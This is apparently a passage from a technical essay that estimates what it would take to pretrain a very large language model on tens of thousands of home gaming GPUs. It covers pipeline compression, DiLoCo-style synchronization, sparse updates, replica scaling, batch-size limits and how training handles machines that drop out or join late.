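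The drawback is a restriction on the model. In each layer, the two matrices that write the results of attention and of the feed-forward network into the running total can vary much less than in an unrestricted model. The embeddings are also split into a fixed part and a trainable part that must stay within the 40 directions. The training software can rotate the whole set of directions slightly about every 500 steps. With this restriction, Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted version.

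Ramasinghe and colleagues call the method lossless, and the receiver does get exactly what the sender had. This doesn't establish that the restricted model learns as well as an ordinary one. They argue that it should, because they saw these matrices settle into a few dominant directions even during ordinary training.

Their experiments support this. A 2-billion-parameter model trained for 12 hours over simulated 80-megabit links reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 23.0 on Wikipedia text, against 23.1 for an uncompressed model with datacenter links. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 32 stages on 64 GPUs in four regions, over links as slow as 60 megabits per second. It kept pace with the same model in a single region, while an uncompressed version was 13 times slower. But the only model they report training to about 20 tokens per parameter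 had just 640 million parameters. It reached a perplexity of 12.5, against 12.6 without compression.

An outside test got a very different result. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) trained models of three sizes on 20 tokens per parameter, with much milder compression than Pluralis uses. They also tested their own method, which learns a separate set of directions for each stage boundary during training. The table gives the loss on unseen text with four pipeline stages.

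| Parameters | Compression | Uncompressed | Subspace network | Learned directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 4× | 3.13 | 3.39 | 3.16 |
| 500 million | 6× | 2.84 | 3.09 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 8× | 2.68 | 3.05 | 2.72 |

The subspace networks did 8% to 14% worse than the uncompressed models. The 1-billion-parameter subspace network had a higher loss than an uncompressed model half its size, which took a quarter of the compute to train. On four benchmarks, the subspace network averaged 37.6%, about the same as the uncompressed model with 150 million parameters. If a gap like this carried over to the 10^25 run, the pool would need more than four times as many cards, or over 117,000, to get the same result.

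That result may not carry over. Janson and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they used a newer optimizer, Muon, although Ramasinghe and colleagues had designed the rival method around a modified Adam. With Adam, the gap at 1 billion parameters grew to 26%, but the uncompressed model in that comparison appears to have used Muon, so some of the difference probably comes from the optimizer. Snewin also says that people outside Pluralis have replicated subspace networks at 1 billion parameters.

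Pluralis-8B doesn't settle the matter either. *Agora* reports that the company compared the run with a reference model trained in a datacenter under the same restriction, so the comparison measures the effect of the unreliable machines but not of the compression. The best evidence both for and against 100-fold compression comes from models of about 640 million parameters, and the favourable result is from the team that invented the method. The estimate of 29,000 cards assumes that compression does not impair training at all.

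Milder compression has better support. Janson and colleagues found that about 250 of 1,024 directions carried 99% of the signal between stages in an ordinary 150-million-parameter model. This is consistent with their finding that compressing four to eight times with learned directions raised the loss by no more than about 2%. When they doubled the compression by also rounding the values to entries in a codebook, the loss rose only a little more, but the 1-billion-parameter model's benchmark average fell from 43.3% to 32.4%. Eightfold compression is too little for a pipeline with one layer per card, but it would be enough for one with 14 billion parameters per card if the owners' PCs had more than 100 GB of main memory.

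### How long one sequence takes

Compression reduces the amount of data sent, but each sequence still has to pass through every pipeline stage in order, forward and then backward, and adding cards doesn't shorten this trip.

An RTX 4090 at 24% MFU takes 0.93 seconds to run the forward and backward passes for 1.5 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens. Over 193 stages, that is 179 seconds, or about three minutes. To process 5.8 trillion tokens in 100 days, the pool must process 671,000 tokens per second. With batches of 16 million tokens, it would have to finish a training step every 24 seconds. But in ordinary training the next step can't begin until the last sequence has finished its forward and backward passes, so each step takes at least three minutes. To stay on schedule, the pool therefore needs batches of at least 120 million tokens, the number it must process in three minutes.

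Counting the cards gives the same answer, since 29,000 cards each working on a sequence of 4,096 tokens have 120 million tokens in progress at once. A smaller model therefore doesn't reduce the number. With 70 billion parameters, a sequence passes through in 43 seconds, but the same compute budget covers 24 trillion tokens, so the pool has to process four times as many tokens per second. For the 10^26 run, one pass takes more than nine minutes and the smallest batch is about 1.2 billion tokens.

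The 24% includes time that cards spend waiting for data, so adding network time to the three minutes would count some of that waiting twice. In the Pluralis-8B run, the GPUs were active 54% of the time on average, so they ran at about 44% of their rated speed while active. The next table uses that speed and adds network time separately. It assumes 100-fold compression, 16-bit values, uploads at 60 megabits per second, and a delay of 40 milliseconds per message, which is half the longest round trip that Pluralis accepted.

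| | 193 stages, state on the card | 21 stages, state in main memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages per sequence, one after another | 384 | 40 |
| Arithmetic | 98 s | 98 s |
| Sending the data | 47 s | 5 s |
| Network delay | 15 s | 2 s |
| One pass | 160 s | 105 s |
| Smallest batch | 107 million tokens | 70 million tokens |

Larger stages remove most of the network time, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same because the sequence still has to pass through all 289 billion parameters. Faster software would shorten the time this arithmetic takes. At the 163 trillion FLOP/s per card that LLMQ reached with mostly 8-bit arithmetic, the pass through 21 stages would take about 51 seconds, and the smallest batch would be 34 million tokens.

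The table assumes that nodes send their results directly to each other. In Pluralis-8B, every message passed through a coordinating machine and so crossed the internet twice. Pluralis tested direct routing in its next run, of a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026, according to the company's *What is Agora?*.

In practice, sequences also wait in queues. Pluralis-8B had only seven stages and processed about 42 sequences per second, with 745 in progress at a time, so each took about 18 seconds on average. The arithmetic for one sequence would take an RTX 4090 about 3 seconds at the speed in the table. The other 15 seconds or so went to queues and the network. Pluralis wanted some queueing because it keeps cards from sitting idle, but at a similar ratio of total time to computing time, a 289-billion-parameter model would need a batch several times the size in the table.

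The smallest batch would also waste most of the pool, because each card would work on one sequence for about a second and then wait for the rest of the step. Sending many sequences through each copy of the model one after another would keep the cards busier, but some would still sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each step and drains at the end. With a three-minute pass and batches of 240 million tokens, cards would lose half their time to this filling and draining, and the pool would need 58,000 of them. Doubling the batch to 480 million tokens would reduce that to 39,000. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on batches of up to 63 million tokens and Pluralis-8B on batches of 8.4 million. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns.

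Extending the run to a year would reduce the pool to 8,000 cards and the smallest batch to 33 million tokens. Shortening sequences from 4,096 tokens to 1,024 reduces the smallest batch almost as much, to 34 million tokens, because the pass through 193 stages then takes only about 51 seconds. But a model trained on these shorter sequences can't learn connections between words more than 1,024 tokens apart. The developer could switch to longer sequences near the end of training, but passes would again take longer for that part of the run.

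The pool could also update the weights while sequences are still in the pipeline, instead of waiting for it to drain. With batches of 16 million tokens, it would make about seven updates during a three-minute pass. The last stage's gradients would hardly be delayed, since it starts the backward pass as soon as it finishes the forward pass. The first stage would receive its gradients about seven updates late. To use them correctly, it would have to keep the old versions of its weights, and seven versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter stage take up 21 GB in 16-bit format. Otherwise it would combine gradients from old weights with activations recomputed from new ones. Pluralis-8B hardly tested this, because a sequence took 18 seconds and a training step about 49.

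Finally, the 150 or so copies of the model could train separately and compare weights only occasionally, which would remove the need for a shared batch of 100 million tokens. A copy spread over 193 cards has 790,000 tokens in progress when every card is busy, so with batches of 4 million tokens it would lose only about a sixth of its time to filling and draining the pipeline. However, the copies' weights drift apart between comparisons, and each comparison requires sending weights over the same home connections.

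## Keeping copies of the model in agreement over home connections

The simplest way to keep the copies of a model in agreement is to exchange full gradients after every training step. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps. With 32 bits per gradient value and a connection of 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes

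2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

or a little over eight days. All 235,000 exchanges would take more than 5,000 years.

The factor of two comes from the usual way of adding gradients, called a ring all-reduce. The machines pass partial sums around a ring until every sum is complete, then pass the finished sums around again. Each machine therefore sends almost twice the size of the gradient, however many machines take part. The calculation ignores computing time and assumes that each machine can hold the whole model, whose training state would occupy almost 11 terabytes. By the same calculation, an exchange takes under ten minutes only for models of up to about 600 million parameters.

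### Training for many steps between exchanges

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which phones and other devices each train on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model. One round of DiLoCo works like this:

1. All replicas start from the same weights, θ.
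2. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps (the inner steps) on its own data, usually with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from θ. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and updates θ (the outer step). It also carries over part of the previous rounds' updates, which is called momentum.

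If H is 500, the replicas exchange data 500 times less often, and Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years falls to about ten. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the outer momentum raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87 in a run with 512 million parameters and eight replicas.

Replicas drift further apart the longer they train alone, which makes their average less useful. In the same setup, the loss was 2.69 with ordinary training, 2.76 with 15 inner steps, 2.81 with 50 and 2.87 with 100. DiLoCo also needs memory for the shared weights and the momentum, about two thirds more than ordinary training by one count, but the PC's main memory can hold these between rounds. In the basic version, all replicas sit idle during the exchange (*LACCO*, 2026).

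Even rare exchanges are too slow if each node has to send a whole large model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth that a 405-billion-parameter model would need. With 300 inner steps between exchanges, a replica needed 0.7 gigabits per second, more than ten times a typical home upload speed, to spend half its time computing.

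### Sending fewer bits

Each number in a pseudo-gradient can also be much less precise than the weights. Prime Intellect sent 8-bit numbers, a quarter the size of 32-bit ones, when it trained INTELLECT-1. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) used 4 bits, one for the sign and three for a power of two, and found no loss of quality in models of up to about a billion parameters. The receiving machines add the numbers in 32-bit precision so that rounding errors don't build up in the sum.

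SparseLoCo, the method in Sarfi and colleagues' paper, goes further by leaving most of the numbers out. It changes what happens after the inner steps:

1. Each replica adds its new pseudo-gradient to what it left unsent in earlier rounds, after shrinking that remainder by 5%.
2. It divides each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 values and selects the largest values in each block, whether positive or negative (top-k selection).
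3. It rounds each selected value to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and sends it with its position in the block.
4. It subtracts what it has sent and keeps the rest for later rounds (error feedback).
5. All replicas average the messages and apply the result to the shared weights.

Error feedback makes such strong compression possible because small changes in a consistent direction accumulate until they are large enough to send. It also serves the role of DiLoCo's outer momentum. Selecting the largest values matters too. When Sarfi and colleagues sent one value in 64, the loss was 2.74 with top-k selection and 3.05 with random selection.

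In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet and report a compression of more than 146 times. They sent only 64 numbers from each block of 4,096. Each number took 14 bits, 12 for its position in the block and 2 for its value, so a block took 896 bits. Sending the full block as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, which is 146 times as much. Compared with the 8-bit numbers used in INTELLECT-1, the saving is 37-fold. Most of each message consists of positions. In theory, 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to that limit added too much overhead.

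At moderate settings, SparseLoCo loses almost no quality compared with ordinary training. With 512 million parameters, eight replicas and 15 inner steps, it reached a loss of 2.70 when it sent one value in 32, against 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training. Its message was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo at 8 bits. But the savings from fewer exchanges and smaller messages can't be fully combined, because each message has to carry more information when there are more inner steps. With 50 inner steps and one value in 64 sent, SparseLoCo had a loss of 2.89, worse than DiLoCo's 2.81. It did better than DiLoCo only when it sent at least one value in 16.

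### Why downloads grow with the number of peers

A ring all-reduce works well when all machines send numbers for the same positions, because the partial sums stay the same size. In SparseLoCo, each replica selects its own positions, so the partial sums grow. If 150 replicas each picked one position in 64 independently, their sum would contain about 90% of all positions. In the Covenant-72B run, each peer therefore uploaded its message once to cloud storage, and every other peer downloaded it from there. With this method, a peer's download grows with the number of peers, while its upload stays the same size.

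For 72 billion parameters, one message is about 2 gigabytes. With 20 contributors, the maximum in that run, each peer has to download 37 gigabytes per round, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues report that the whole exchange took only 70 seconds at that limit. The two times would roughly agree if the limit were in megabytes instead of megabits.

With SparseLoCo, each peer uploads 14/64 of a bit per parameter and downloads that amount from every other replica. An all-reduce with 4-bit numbers moves about 8 bits per parameter regardless of how many replicas take part, so beyond about 38 replicas a peer downloads more with SparseLoCo. SparseLoCo's small uploads are still an advantage on most home connections, where uploads are slower than downloads, but it needs someone to run cloud storage.

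### Exchanging data during training

Douillard and colleagues' Streaming DiLoCo combines 4-bit numbers with two other changes. The replicas divide the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronize one fragment at a time. With 100 inner steps and two fragments, for example, they would exchange the first after step 100 and the second after step 150. They also keep training during the transfer. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own newer version.

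In a test with 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, this method reduced the data exchanged from 441 terabytes to 1.1 and cut the peak load by a factor of eight. The loss was 2.66, against 2.67 for ordinary training. With 250 billion tokens, both methods reached 2.45. But these runs had only two replicas, and Douillard and colleagues wrote that scaling to more replicas was the work most needed next.

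Streaming spreads the same number of bits over more time, so it helps only if the connection can carry the total in the time available. The blended weights are also slightly out of date. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but they recommend no more than five because longer delays saved little time. However, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that, with 1.5 billion parameters, training that continued during the exchange without dividing the model into fragments became unstable and failed after 500 to 900 steps. It also reports that a five-step overlap saved almost no time over slow connections. LACCO describes variants that overlap the transfer with a whole round of inner steps, which hides more of the transfer time but makes the updates more out of date.

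Sarfi and colleagues combined streaming with SparseLoCo to train a 1-billion-parameter model with eight replicas. This cut the peak load by a factor of three without raising the loss.

### Averaging a few weights at a time

Pluralis uses a different method based on SPARTA (sparse parameter averaging), in which the replicas average only a small random part of their weights, typically 5%. All the replicas average the same positions, so they can use an all-reduce, and the traffic per machine doesn't grow with the number of replicas.

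Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncMesh*, developed an asynchronous form for Pluralis. A replica continues training while the others compute the average, so the result is out of date when it arrives. The replica corrects it as follows:

new weight = old average + d

Here d is a running estimate of how far the replica's own weights move during such a delay. If all replicas move about the same distance on average, adding d to the old average gives a good estimate of the current one.

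Averaging 5% of the weights reduces the expected disagreement between replicas by about 5%, and further training increases it again. Ajanthan and colleagues prove that the replicas eventually agree, but for SPARTA the proof requires a learning rate (the size of each update) proportional to the share of weights averaged, and their experiments used the normal learning rate. A 1-billion-parameter model still matched fully synchronized training, though this favourable result comes from the company that builds on the method. According to *Agora*, the replicas in the Pluralis-8B run averaged 5% of the parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged about once every 400 steps. The replicas are therefore never exactly equal during training.

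### Sending one stage instead of the whole model

In a pipeline, a card has to synchronize only with the other cards that hold the same stage. The cards that together hold one copy of the 289-billion-parameter model can also upload at the same time, each over its own home connection. The next table gives the upload time for one synchronization at 60 megabits per second.

| Method | Bits sent per parameter | Whole 289-billion model from one home | One 1.5-billion stage |
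| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit gradients | 64 | 3.6 days | 27 minutes |
| 16-bit gradients | 32 | 1.8 days | 13 minutes |
| 8-bit pseudo-gradients | 16 | 21 hours | 7 minutes |
| 4-bit pseudo-gradients | 8 | 11 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| 5% of weights, in 16 bits | 1.6 | 2.1 hours | 40 seconds |
| SparseLoCo, one value in 64 | 0.22 | 18 minutes | 5.5 seconds |

The first five rows assume an all-reduce, which sends each number about twice. The SparseLoCo row leaves out downloads. With 150 replicas of a stage, each card would download 6.1 gigabytes per round, which would take 14 minutes at 60 megabits per second or 98 seconds at 500.

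These times are short compared with the inner steps. In the 100-day run for 10^25 FLOP, each of the 150 copies processes about 4,500 tokens per second, so an inner step on a batch of 4 million tokens takes 15 minutes, and 30 steps take more than seven hours. Even if the cards stopped to exchange 4-bit pseudo-gradients after every 30 steps, they would lose less than 1% of their time. The pipeline's messages put more load on the connection, since activations and their gradients occupy about a quarter of a card's upload capacity even with 100-fold compression.

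Holding larger stages in the PC's main memory makes synchronization harder. A 14-billion-parameter stage takes half an hour to exchange at 4 bits per number. With stages this large, each copy needs only 21 cards, so the same 29,000 cards would form about 1,400 copies instead of 150. With SparseLoCo, each card would have to download more than 500 gigabytes per round. Having more copies also affects how well the model learns.

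### What many replicas cost in learning

Charles and colleagues at Google did the most systematic study of how the number of replicas affects DiLoCo's performance. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with one, two, four or eight replicas and 30 inner steps. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they tested with up to four replicas. The table gives the loss with ordinary training and the change under DiLoCo.

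| Parameters | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The outer step slightly improves the result even with a single replica, which has nothing to synchronize with. Adding replicas raises the loss, but by less for larger models.

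Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a loss 1% or 2% higher is equivalent to training with noticeably less compute. Epoch AI estimates from these results that using eight replicas is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5, which is a fair average. Based on Charles and colleagues' trend for ordinary training, the loss with eight replicas corresponds to dividing the compute by about 2.2 at 35 million parameters, 1.4 at 550 million and 1.25 at 2.4 billion.

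Epoch AI's factor of six for 10,000 nodes assumes that each eightfold increase in nodes adds another factor of 1.5. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and 10,000 is 1,250 times the largest number of copies in the study. The example run is much closer to the data because its 29,000 cards form only 150 copies. The same trend gives a factor of 2.7 for those 150 copies and 3.3 for the 480 copies in the 10^26 run.

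The pool could make up for a factor of 2.7 by running for almost nine months instead of 100 days. Adding cards is less effective, because the new cards form more copies of the model and increase the loss further. To finish in 100 days, the pool would need about 98,000 cards, forming about 500 copies. For 10^26 FLOP, it would need about 1.3 million cards.

*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, October 2026) tests part of this extrapolation. The researchers trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 64 replicas and a 512-million-parameter model with up to 96. They kept the total batch size fixed, so each replica's share shrank as they added replicas. They also compared several inner optimizers, including AdamW and the newer Muon, SOAP and SPlus.

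With AdamW and 64 replicas, the larger model reached a loss of 2.881. The smaller model reached 2.880 with ordinary training and about an eighth of the compute, so the 64 replicas wasted about seven eighths of their work. Epoch AI's trend predicts a little over half. The table shows the factor by which the replicas effectively divide the compute for the 512-million-parameter model, calculated in the same way from each optimizer's results with ordinary training at the two sizes.

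| | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 64 replicas | 96 replicas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's trend | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| AdamW | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8 | 16 |
| Muon | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| SOAP | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| SPlus | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The conversion is rough because it rests on two model sizes, but the pattern is clear. Epoch AI's figure for eight replicas holds up, but its extrapolation is far too optimistic for AdamW, the optimizer that Charles and colleagues used. SOAP stays close to the extrapolated trend, and SPlus does better than the trend. The SPlus row makes the optimizer look somewhat better than it is, because its baseline, ordinary training, has a higher loss with SPlus than with SOAP. A developer with a datacenter would use SOAP, and compared with such a run, using 96 replicas with SPlus divides the compute by about 2.4.

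More frequent synchronization would not fix most of this. When Belilovsky and colleagues averaged the smaller model's weights after every step, using AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss was 3.16, compared with 3.21 for 30 inner steps and 2.88 for ordinary training. The replicas hardly have time to drift apart in one step. The gap arises because each replica runs its own noisy gradient through the optimizer before averaging, whereas ordinary training averages the gradients first. AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so errors that many parameters share survive in the update. SOAP and SPlus first rotate the gradient to separate these shared errors, which spreads the noise more evenly.

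These optimizers need more memory, which is scarce on a gaming card. For a square weight matrix, their extra matrices hold about four numbers per weight, compared with two for Adam's averages.

Using many replicas would probably raise the loss less in larger models. With SPlus and 64 replicas, the loss rose by 3.1% at 178 million parameters but only by 1.4% at 512 million. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas and 50 inner steps, and its loss was 2.36 with SparseLoCo and 2.37 with DiLoCo, against 2.34 for ordinary training. If the improvement continues up to the example's 289 billion parameters, the factor of 2.7 for 150 copies is too high. However, none of these controlled comparisons combines a large model with many replicas. The largest model, with 10 billion parameters, used at most four replicas, and the test with 96 replicas used a model about 560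 times smaller than the example.

### How large a batch is still useful

Belilovsky and colleagues could give each of 96 replicas a small batch of about 20,000 tokens, but a pipeline of 193 gaming cards needs about 790,000 tokens in progress. With 150 copies of the model, each on its own pipeline, the total is about 120 million tokens per step, whether the copies synchronize after every step or only occasionally.

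A batch of this size has diminishing returns. The gradient of a batch is an estimate of the direction that would improve the model on all text, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. As long as noise dominates, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Once the estimate is accurate, more text hardly changes the direction, and the model still needs many steps because the best direction changes as the weights change. A standard approximation, which OpenAI researchers published in 2018, is

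tokens needed = minimum × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of tokens. Beyond it, most of the additional text is wasted.

This limits how many cards can help. Suppose the critical size for the 289-billion-parameter model is 63 million tokens, the largest batch DeepSeek-V3 used, and 5.8 trillion tokens are enough at that size. Ordinary training then takes 92,000 steps of at least three minutes each, or about 190 days. About 15,000 cards can work at once, each on one sequence. If 29,000 cards joined with batches of 120 million tokens, the run would need 45% more text and take 145 days, saving only a quarter of the time with almost twice as many cards. With unlimited cards, the approximation gives a minimum of about 95 days. Nobody has measured the critical size for a model trained this way, so it could be higher or lower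 than 63 million tokens.

DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training. When Charles and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the batch, ordinary training got much worse, but DiLoCo with one replica hardly changed. In their fitted formula, the best total batch grows with the 0.47 power of the number of parameters and the 0.34 power of the number of replicas. Eight replicas therefore work best with about twice the total batch of one replica, and 150 replicas with about 5.5 times as much, so each replica's share shrinks as replicas are added.

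The formula gives plausible batch sizes if its results are in sequences of 2,048 tokens, the length used in the study. For 289 billion parameters, the best batch is then about 3.5 million tokens with one replica and 19 million with 150. The pool needs at least six times the larger figure to keep its cards busy. This doesn't rule out a batch of 120 million tokens, since the formula estimates the batch size with the lowest loss, not the largest acceptable one, and extrapolates from models of at most 2.4 billion parameters. But the penalty for an oversized batch would add to the penalty for many replicas, and the experiments with dozens of replicas used total batches of only a few million tokens.

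A developer can trade one penalty for the other. If ten copies exchange gradients at every step, they act as a single replica with a batch of about 8 million tokens. The pool then has 15 replicas instead of 150, and the total batch is still 120 million tokens. However, even with 4-bit gradients, each three minutes of computing requires 3.3 minutes of uploading, so the cards would be idle more than half the time unless the developer could overlap computing with uploading or compress the gradients further.

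Extending the run to a year reduces both penalties. The run would then need 8,000 cards, forming about 41 copies of the model. Belilovsky and colleagues' experiments cover that number of copies, but only for small models. The run's batches would contain 33 million tokens, about half the size of DeepSeek-V3's largest.

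## Machines that leave, lag or send bad results

Owners of gaming PCs switch them off, lose their internet connections and sometimes submit fake results. Ordinary training software fails if even one machine drops out.

### Why one missing machine stops a run

Datacenter software numbers each GPU when the job starts and is designed for a set of GPUs that stays the same throughout. When the GPUs exchange gradients, each one waits for data from the others. If one disappears, the rest wait until a time limit expires, and then the software ends the whole job. The operator has to restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and loses the work done since.

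Datacenters can tolerate this because their GPUs rarely fail. According to *Agora*, Meta's training run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty GPUs or memory. At the same failure rate per card, a pool of 29,000 gaming cards would be interrupted about every 1.75 hours.

But owners leave far more often than GPUs break. The Pluralis-8B run had about 60 outside contributors online at a time and 607 departures in about five weeks, so the average stay was about three and a half days. If 29,000 owners behaved the same way, a card would leave every ten seconds. A copy of the 289-billion-parameter model spread over 193 cards would lose a card every 26 minutes. Restarting from a checkpoint each time would leave almost no time for training.

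### Continuing without the missing machine

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to handle nodes that leave or fail. Each node sends a heartbeat signal every two seconds, and the software removes any node that hasn't sent one for six seconds. A node that shuts down normally sends a farewell message so the others don't have to wait. If a node fails during an exchange, the remaining nodes try again without it. This worked well when nodes left one at a time. When 4 of 12 disappeared together, the team went back to a checkpoint because losing so many at once threatened the stability of training.

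In a large pool, at least one machine is nearly always missing, so a retry will often fail too. If each of 150 replicas has a 1% chance of failing during an exchange, all of them succeed only 22% of the time. In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with several hundred volunteers and concluded that at least one would have network trouble in most training steps. Their system, DeDLOC, therefore averages in small groups whose members change from round to round, so a failure affects only one group. With groups of 12, two rounds are enough to average 144 replicas.

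Pluralis accepts incomplete averages instead. In Snewin's example of the risk, three nodes each average a third of the numbers. If one fails partway through, nobody averages its third, and the other two continue with different values. During Node0, the run before Pluralis-8B, some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers.

For Pluralis-8B, the company let only its own machines average the weights. Contributors sent in their weights and received the result, so if one left, that average didn't include their weights. A node that didn't receive the result in time kept its own values until a later round. A node that failed in two of its last three rounds shut itself down, because by then its weights might have drifted too far from the other nodes' weights.

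### Sending work around slow cards

If every copy of the model ran on a fixed chain of cards, one missing card would stop the whole chain. Pluralis instead has a coordinating machine route each sequence through the pipeline. At each stage, this machine chooses among the replicas that are online, giving more work to faster ones. It also keeps the activations it sent to each stage, so another replica can redo the work if a card goes offline.

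The gradient is correct only if the same card runs both the forward and the backward pass, because the replicas' weights differ slightly between averaging rounds. When Pluralis sent backward passes to randomly chosen replicas in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps. The coordinating machine therefore sends the backward pass to the original card and uses another replica only if that card is unavailable.

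At the departure rate in the Pluralis-8B run, with 193 stages and a three-minute pass, about 6% of sequences would lose a card between its forward and backward passes. This is far milder than random routing, but nobody has measured how such losses affect learning.

Routing can also favour slow machines. Node0 initially put new machines at the front of the queue so that the coordinating machines could quickly measure their speed. Slow machines kept joining and leaving, and each took work from faster ones, which reduced the whole run's throughput. Snewin reports that putting new machines at the back solved the problem.

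A pipeline can't run faster than its slowest stage, so Pluralis assigns new machines to the stages that need more capacity. Even so, the Pluralis-8B run processed fewer tokens per second around step 38,000, when one stage lost many cards, and again around step 52,000, when there were too few coordinating machines. The loss rose near step 40,000, after many contributors left at once, and took a few thousand steps to recover, which is a day or more at about 49 seconds per step.

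### How much failure training tolerates

Pluralis ran stress tests on a model with about 1 billion parameters. In one, each stage had up to 16 identical L40S cards, and the team slowed some of the cards' connections until the slowest card processed about a tenth as much text as the busiest. About 87 nodes joined and 87 left during the test. The loss stayed close to that of an undisturbed run.

The team then added 36 nodes with a network delay of 80 milliseconds. Some averaging rounds took more than four and a half minutes, and seven of the new nodes shut themselves down after repeated failures. The loss kept falling, but more slowly until the failing nodes had shut down.

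The test supports the claim in *Agora* that training tolerates tenfold differences in speed, but those differences came from the network, not the cards. A mix of gaming cards should be easier in this respect, since an RTX 5090 is only about three times as fast as an RTX 3090. Cards with less memory or different software could cause other problems that would not show up in a test on identical cards.

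In a separate test, the team deliberately made averaging fail, at first in one round out of five for some nodes and later in every round. The loss curve flattened between steps 9,000 and 12,000, when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes were completing the rounds. It steepened again as the faulty nodes left, and the loss fell from 3.04 at about step 14,000 to 2.97 at the end.

If at least 85% of replicas must take part in each round, a stage with 150 replicas could have up to 22 missing. But the 85% figure comes from a single run in which the type and rate of failure kept changing. Some nodes failed in every round, so their weights could drift much further than those of a node that misses one round by chance. A pool with many short, random failures might tolerate more than 15% of its nodes being absent.

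### Nearly seven hours to join

A machine that joins partway through a run starts with an old copy of the weights. If the other machines included that copy in their average straight away, it would pull them back towards an earlier state. In the INTELLECT-1 run, all nodes paused while a new node downloaded the current state, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues had also tried letting nodes join without a pause, but saw small spikes in the loss. Pausing was acceptable because new nodes joined only every few days, but it wouldn't work in a pool where a machine joins every ten seconds.

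In the Pluralis-8B run, contributors downloaded a checkpoint from cloud storage, where Pluralis saved a new one every 500 steps. They then caught up in two phases:

- **400 steps of weight synchronization.** The newcomer receives averaged weights but contributes nothing. At 5% every 20 steps, it takes that long to replace them all.
- **100 steps of optimizer synchronization.** The newcomer processes real text to bring Adam's running averages up to date, but the others still ignore its weights. After 100 steps, the old values make up only 0.6% of Adam's average of squared gradients.

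*Agora* reports no significant spikes in the loss when newcomers finished these phases. But at 49 seconds per step, the phases take 5.4 and 1.4 hours, a total of 6.8 hours. The table shows how much time remains after that, ignoring the download and any wait for admission.

| Time lent in one session | Time left for full participation | Share of session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0% |
| 8 hours | 1.2 hours | 15% |
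| 24 hours | 17.2 hours | 72% |
| 3.5 days | 77 hours | 92% |

Even 15%, or 1.2 hours, overstates a card's contribution in an eight-hour session. When a card leaves, the run loses any changes to its weights that the other cards haven't yet averaged. In 1.2 hours, the card takes part in only four averaging rounds, which cover a fifth of its weights. A PC lent for one evening or night would therefore contribute almost nothing to its own stage, though during optimizer synchronization it would still pass activations and gradients to other stages, which can learn from them.

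The same rule would delay joining machines even more in the 10^25 run, because its steps take longer. At three minutes per step, 500 steps take 25 hours. If the 150 copies train separately, with steps of 15 minutes, joining takes more than five days.

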